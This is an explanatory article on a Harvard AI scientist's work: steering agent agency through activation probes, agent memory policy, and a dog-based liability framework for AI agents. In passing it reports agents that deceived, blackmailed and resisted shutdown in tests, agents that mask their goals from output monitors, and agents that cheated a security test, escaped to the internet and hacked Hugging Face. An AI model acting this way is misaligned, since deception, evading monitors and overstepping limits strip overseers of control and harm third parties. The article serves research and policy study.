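The Center tasked him with leading efforts to measure and guide the agency of AI systems, developing benchmarks that go beyond "intelligence", and helping build its capacity to do AI research in-house. Joseph treats agency as separate from intelligence and as depending on how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues its goals. His staff biography describes the first task as "measuring and controlling" agency, which is a stronger aim than guiding it.

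A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems, and most benchmarks measure how well a system solves problems. The job advertisement, Harvard Law School's *Chief AI Scientist* (2025), gives a better idea of what the Center wanted to measure instead. The scientist would lead two research programmes, "Benchmarking Beyond Intelligence" and "Agentic AI". The duties included researching debates about machine sentience (whether a machine could feel anything) and leading a "Benchmarking Consciousness Workstream". The announcement doesn't mention sentience or consciousness, so the Center may have changed the plan or just left those words out.

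The benchmarking programme was meant to show where experts in different fields agree and disagree, and to give policymakers and the public evidence for their decisions. The new scientist would design the research agenda with faculty, build a team, publish, and represent the Center in public. The scientist might also oversee the production of AI tools, datasets and machine learning models, which is probably much of what the announcement meant by research infrastructure. Some of the work would be for the Center's Applied Social Media Lab, which was developing tools with AI components.

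Candidates needed an advanced degree in a technical field and at least eight years of relevant experience. Joseph had finished his doctorate 11 years before. Harvard Law School also wanted someone who could work with people outside engineering, lead groups with different agendas towards agreement, and change course in response to experiments or new ideas.

Zittrain, who had worked with Joseph on several projects and shared a classroom with him that spring, welcomed him and praised his curiosity, humility and commitment to technology in the public interest. Alex Pascal, the Center's new executive director, cited Joseph's technical expertise and experience in several sectors, and expected him to strengthen the Center's research, convening of experts and tool-building. Employers usually offer such praise when they announce a hire.

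Joseph is also a Lecturer on Law at Harvard, a visiting scientist at MIT and Chief Science Officer of Covariance. The advertisement for the Chief AI Scientist job described it as full-time, and Harvard's pages don't show how he divides his time. The advertisement also gave an expected end date of 30 June 2026, with renewal possible if there was money and a need. The Law School page that lists him for spring 2027 still gives his title as Chief AI Scientist, so the Center has probably renewed the appointment.

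## Research and public views on AI agents, 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, two months after the Berkman Klein Center announced his appointment, Joseph published a proposal for measuring and controlling the agency of AI systems, the first task in his remit. Seán Boddy, a colleague at the Center, was first author of the paper, *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025). It begins with tests in which agents built on large language models (LLMs) deceived people, resorted to blackmail and resisted shutdown. Boddy and Joseph regard such behaviour as an ordinary result of how developers now train models, and expect it to become more dangerous as models become more capable.

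Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had proposed avoiding the danger with "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world but does not act in it. Boddy and Joseph expected companies to keep building agents anyway, so they looked for a way to limit how agentic a system is without giving up agents.

### Measuring agency apart from intelligence

Most benchmarks for AI agents count how many tasks an agent completes. Boddy and Joseph argue that this mixes agency with intelligence. Suppose one agent finishes 80% of its tasks because it reasons well, and another finishes 80% because it never gives up or stops to ask. They get the same score, but the second is more likely to carry on with something its user would have stopped.

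In the paper, Boddy and Joseph divide agency into three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently an agent keeps the same preferences across tasks. A rigid travel-booking agent might choose the cheapest flight every time, even for a user who has to arrive by noon. Independent operation is how far the agent proceeds without a human. If the user gives no departure date, an independent agent might take one from the user's calendar instead of asking. Goal persistence is how hard the agent keeps trying to reach a goal when it meets obstacles. If the first booking fails, a persistent agent might try a second airline and then the railway. Boddy and Joseph chose these dimensions because they came up most often in writing on agency in fields from biology to law, and they call them a starting point.

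In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on anthropology and sociology to dispute the common assumption in AI research that agency is purely a property of an individual system. The travel agent example gives their objection some support, because how independently the agent can operate depends partly on whether its user has given it a credit card. Measuring the model alone would miss that.

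### Agency sliders

The proposed method adapts work by Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) on how a chatbot represents its user. As a language model processes text, each layer outputs a long list of numbers, called activations. Chen and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of those numbers, to detect how the model represented the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They could also change this representation by altering the activations, and they built a dashboard that let users do so.

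Boddy and Joseph want a similar slider for each dimension of agency, running from −1 to 1. Researchers would first train probes on multi-step scenarios. For persistence, say, a reader probe would score how much of it the activations show, and a control probe would supply a direction v in which to push them. While the agent worked, software would shift the activations h at selected layers,

h ← h + αv,

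where α is the size of the push. A controller would keep adjusting α until the reader probe's score matched the slider. If the reader scored the agent's persistence at 0.6 and the operator had set the slider to −0.2, the controller would push against persistence until the score came down to −0.2. An agent can write reassuring things while pursuing something else, and Boddy and Joseph argue that this method would be harder to fool than a monitor that reads only the agent's output.

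They see four uses for such a measure in regulation:

- Regulators could require developers to test high-risk agents before release, much as carmakers crash-test cars, and to show that an agent stays controllable and within its designated level of agency under adversarial conditions.
- Policymakers could set lower limits for sensitive fields, guided by a common scheme such as the risk categories in the EU's AI Act.
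- Insurers could charge more for high-agency systems in sensitive settings, which would give companies a reason to build safer ones. Boddy and Joseph's precedent is the part insurers played in the spread of airbags.
- Governments could set a hard ceiling on agency, beyond which nobody may develop or deploy a system, to prevent harm on the scale of a whole society.

The paper proposes a method but reports no experiment. Boddy and Joseph hypothesise that probes will work for agency, and they say the approach still needs testing across domains and kinds of agent. In January 2026 Joseph wrote that the Berkman Klein Center had a project under way on measuring and finely controlling the agency of LLM-based agents. The Center's *Ethics and Governance of AI* page, which lists its work up to November 2026, shows no results from that project. The page also omits the original paper, so the project may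 have results that aren't listed there. It lists a dashboard for inspecting models' internal workings, released in December 2025, but the summary doesn't mention agency.

A test would have to establish what the slider's numbers mean. Boddy and Joseph define a push of size 1 as one that moves the reader probe's score by one standard deviation on a set of calibration tasks, which they say would keep the slider's meaning stable across models. But the size of a standard deviation depends on the model. If one model's persistence varies widely over the calibration tasks and another's hardly varies, the same setting would change the first model a lot and the second very little. A legal ceiling would therefore need to be tied to some outside measure of behaviour.

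It is also unclear whether an operator can lower agency without lowering usefulness. Boddy and Joseph propose setting each dimension of agency separately to suit the job. For critical infrastructure, they suggest low rigidity and low independence, with high persistence for reliability. A research assistant might have more independence, but low rigidity so that it stays responsive to guidance. Because they treat agency as separate from intelligence, they think even a highly capable system could run with less agency in sensitive contexts. They accept some loss of usefulness, promising only "some of the benefits" of agents.

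How much is lost depends on whether the two properties can be separated inside a model. By the paper's definition, a persistent agent adapts its strategy when the first attempt fails, which takes intelligence as well as doggedness. If the same direction carries both persistence and the ability to replan, turning it down would make the agent worse at its job.

### What agents remember, and whom they serve

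Joseph's other publication that September, *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* (Frazier and Joseph, 2025), is about who should control what an agent remembers about the consumer using it. His co-author, Kevin Frazier, runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas. The memories are mostly short inferences about the user, which the agent stores in ordinary language and consults when it handles later requests.

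Frazier and Joseph compare the agent to a longtime executive assistant who knows your preferred plane seat and your social security number. An agent that remembers everything is convenient, but if you go to the pub after long days of meetings, it may start reserving a table when you are trying to drink less. An agent that asks permission for each memory is tedious, and users may give up and share everything, as many do with website cookies. Forgetting can also be dangerous. In one of their examples, a user tells the agent to forget a peanut allergy, later forgets having done so, and asks it to order lunch.

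Frazier and Joseph worry mainly about lock-in. If users can't take their memories to a rival's agent, they have to start from scratch, and the company that holds the memories gains market power. Mobile phone customers had a milder form of this problem when changing carrier meant getting a new number. A right to export the data may not be enough, because one agent's note that a user "prefers emails that get quickly to the point" could be interpreted by another as "ignores email niceties". Frazier and Joseph suggest that regulators could instead require the old agent to brief the new one, if necessary by answering thousands of questions. But the old agent might leak an employer's secrets, they warn, and a company might train its agents to brief others badly. Most of the article consists of questions, and its firmest recommendation is that policymakers set rules for memory quickly.

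In a look back at 2025, written in January 2026, Joseph said he had spent much of the holidays using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had needed to correct it far less than a few months earlier. He thought such tools were now better than most junior engineers and researchers he had worked with at writing code and at designing and running experiments, though they still needed considerable oversight. This left him unsure how to staff his own organisation, since he thought it equally wrong to carry on as if LLMs didn't exist and to never hire another junior engineer. He also struggled to see how white-collar workers who did not embrace the tools would keep up with those who did, and hoped this was a failure of his imagination.

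Joseph argued that as systems become more capable than the people who use them, developers must build them to look after the user's interests. Besides the project on agency, he mentioned one to detect changes in a model's loyalty (whether it is following the user's instruction or one that its provider trained into it), but he gave no results.

Joseph, Jonathan Zittrain and Alex Pascal held a closed workshop for experts from several fields on 9 February, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards an Internet Ecosystem for Sane Autonomous Agents* (2026). Participants discussed how people could oversee agents and whether standards for identifying them should come from industry, regulation or the kind of collaboration that produced the internet's protocols. Joseph and Zittrain organised a longer workshop in March. Its questions included whether agents should carry something like license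 plates and how closely to tie them to the people who create them, according to the Center's *Building the Infrastructure of the Agentic Age* (2026). The Center reported that participants left with "concrete, actionable ideas" but did not list any.

Also in March, Joseph and Zittrain replied to *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, J. B. Branch's essay in Issues in Science and Technology on the harm that AI companions do to teenagers. Branch wrote that federal regulation of chatbots that act as friends, romantic partners or therapists is dangerously limited. Joseph and Zittrain praised the analysis but thought it missed a more basic problem, that chatbots don't disclose what role they are playing. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions* (2026), they wanted providers to require minors to choose the chatbot's role at the start of each conversation.

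Another letter in the same forum, Issues in Science and Technology's *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, went further, calling for categorical limits on the design and deployment of some systems. Choosing a role would tell a teenager what the chatbot is supposed to be, but the protection would depend on which roles the provider offered and whether the chatbot kept to the one chosen.

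### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Joseph's work on legal responsibility for agents builds on an idea from Jordi Weinstock, a senior adviser at the Center. About eight years ago, Weinstock led a Harvard Law School reading group on autonomous vehicles, where he used dogs to show students how the law deals with harm caused by something that isn't human. He told Roden (2026), in *What happens if an AI agent goes rogue and causes harm?*, that you sue the owner if a Pomeranian bites you, but there is no one to sue if a wolf does. He credits Zittrain and Joseph with helping him expand the idea over the last couple of years, partly through the course they taught together.

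The expanded "canine agentic framework" sorts AI systems by how dangerous and how domesticated they are. Domesticated here means responsive to an accountable person or organisation (the principal). *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes four categories and the medieval English practice behind them.

| Category | Medieval treatment | AI example | Who is liable for harm |
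|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian: low danger, owned | Considered safe | New York City's MyCity chatbot, which gave businesses false legal advice | The company or agency behind it |
| Pit bull: high danger, owned | Regulated through its owner | A system that prioritises emergency-room patients | The hospital or manufacturer, under closer regulation |
| Fox: low danger, unowned | Tolerated | An open-source model that thousands of developers have modified | Often unclear, though a malicious or extremely careless creator could be liable |
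| Wolf: high danger, unowned | Actively eliminated | Future agents that earn money and create more agents | Perhaps nobody under existing law |

On 20 November 2026 the Berkman Klein Center announced the framework and a "New Charter of the AI Forest", named after the Charter of the Forest of medieval England. The abstract of the accompanying law article, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), describes the remedies. An owned agent would wear a "digital collar", an identification system that lists its capabilities and principal. An agent with no identifiable principal could incorporate, much as a company does, and would then need assets or insurance to use the open network. Boddy and his co-authors think some ownerless agents would incorporate to avoid losing network access. The blog names only Boddy, so it is unclear from the post whether Joseph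 is a co-author.

The categories are clear in theory, but a real case can fit more than one. Farrar's nearest example of a wolf is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Domestication covers both whether an agent obeys someone and whether someone must answer for it. These agents were closer to a pit bull that had slipped its leash, because they had escaped control but everyone knew whose they were, and a court would at least know which company to question.

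Ownership is also complicated for the tame categories. Fung (2026) notes in *AI dog collars* that nobody at City Hall wrote the code for MyCity's model, but somebody at the AI vendor did. *Acting with AI* (2026) rejects the idea that an AI's autonomy breaks the chain of human accountability, and points out that tort law, the law of compensation for harm, can already divide liability among several parties. On this view, there may be fewer true wolves than the framework suggests, because a harmful agent will often have a developer, a host and a user whom a court could hold liable.

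A collar also assumes a single agent to put it on. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that AIs can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, and that even today one agent is often an ensemble of instances based on several models. Shruti Rajagopalan raises a different objection, to incorporating agents. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she argues that legal personhood for agents is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols, have acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. An incorporated agent with no such human could still pay damages from its insurance, but there would be nobody to prosecute.

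### "Something like a new species"

Joseph gave the fullest account of his views in an interview with Harvard Magazine on 15 October 2026, *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* (Farrar, 2026). He said that some agents are "probably better understood as entities" than as tools, and that many will have no principal who can control them or answer for them. He expects that people will have to coexist with such agents and thinks this is possible.

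Farrar asked whether coexistence was a choice, since people build the agents. Joseph replied that AI systems may not generally remain under humanity's collective control, both because competition rewards speed over safety and because training a frontier model is often more like steering the growth of an organism than building a machine. If humanity is heading toward a loss of control, he said, he finds it helpful to view independent, self-governing agents as "something like a new species". His comparison is conditional and covers only those agents, though the headline presented it as general advice about AI.

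He also named two limits to the animal analogy. People have moral intuitions about animals that they may not want to apply to AI agents. They also tend to picture an animal's harm as a single violent act, whereas a swarm of agents, each fairly low-risk, might do harm that appears only over time and in the aggregate. This second limit is a problem for the canine framework, because a regulator who rated each agent separately would class them all as harmless foxes and miss their combined harm.

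Joseph doubts that people will always be able to shut a dangerous agent down. They would have to trace the harm to a rogue agent, find the hardware it runs on and the person responsible, and have a way to force the hardware off. Any of these steps could fail if the agent ran outside a government's reach or across many machines with no single owner. The same problem limits the agency sliders, which work only while whoever runs the model is willing to use them.

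Alex Pascal, the Center's executive director, asks in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert* why policymakers should treat AI differently from other products when they weigh its usefulness, harms and safety. He wants them to say what the technology should be for, then set incentives and accountability for those who develop and deploy it, and focus less on rules for different kinds of system. This differs from the canine framework, which begins by sorting systems into kinds. Pascal also thinks a disproportionate share of policy attention goes to frontier models and catastrophic risk, and wants more of it to go to AI in areas such as healthcare, finance and employment. Joseph calls the familiar concerns about AI extremely important, but prefers to work on what is "around the next corner".

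Pascal and Joseph differ in emphasis on how much people can still steer AI. Pascal says governments should not passively accept that superhuman general-purpose AI is inevitable, while Joseph is already planning for agents that nobody controls. Pascal also worries about truly autonomous agents, and he hopes the Hugging Face incident was a wake-up call. Both men blame competitive pressure for the pace of development. Joseph's article on memory, which draws lessons from phone companies and app stores, proposes the kind of product regulation that Pascal favours, and the canine framework leaves ordinary liability in place for any system with an owner. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about the framework's "wolves", agents with no company or person behind them. Pascal's incentives work on companies and people, so regulators would need another way to reach these agents.
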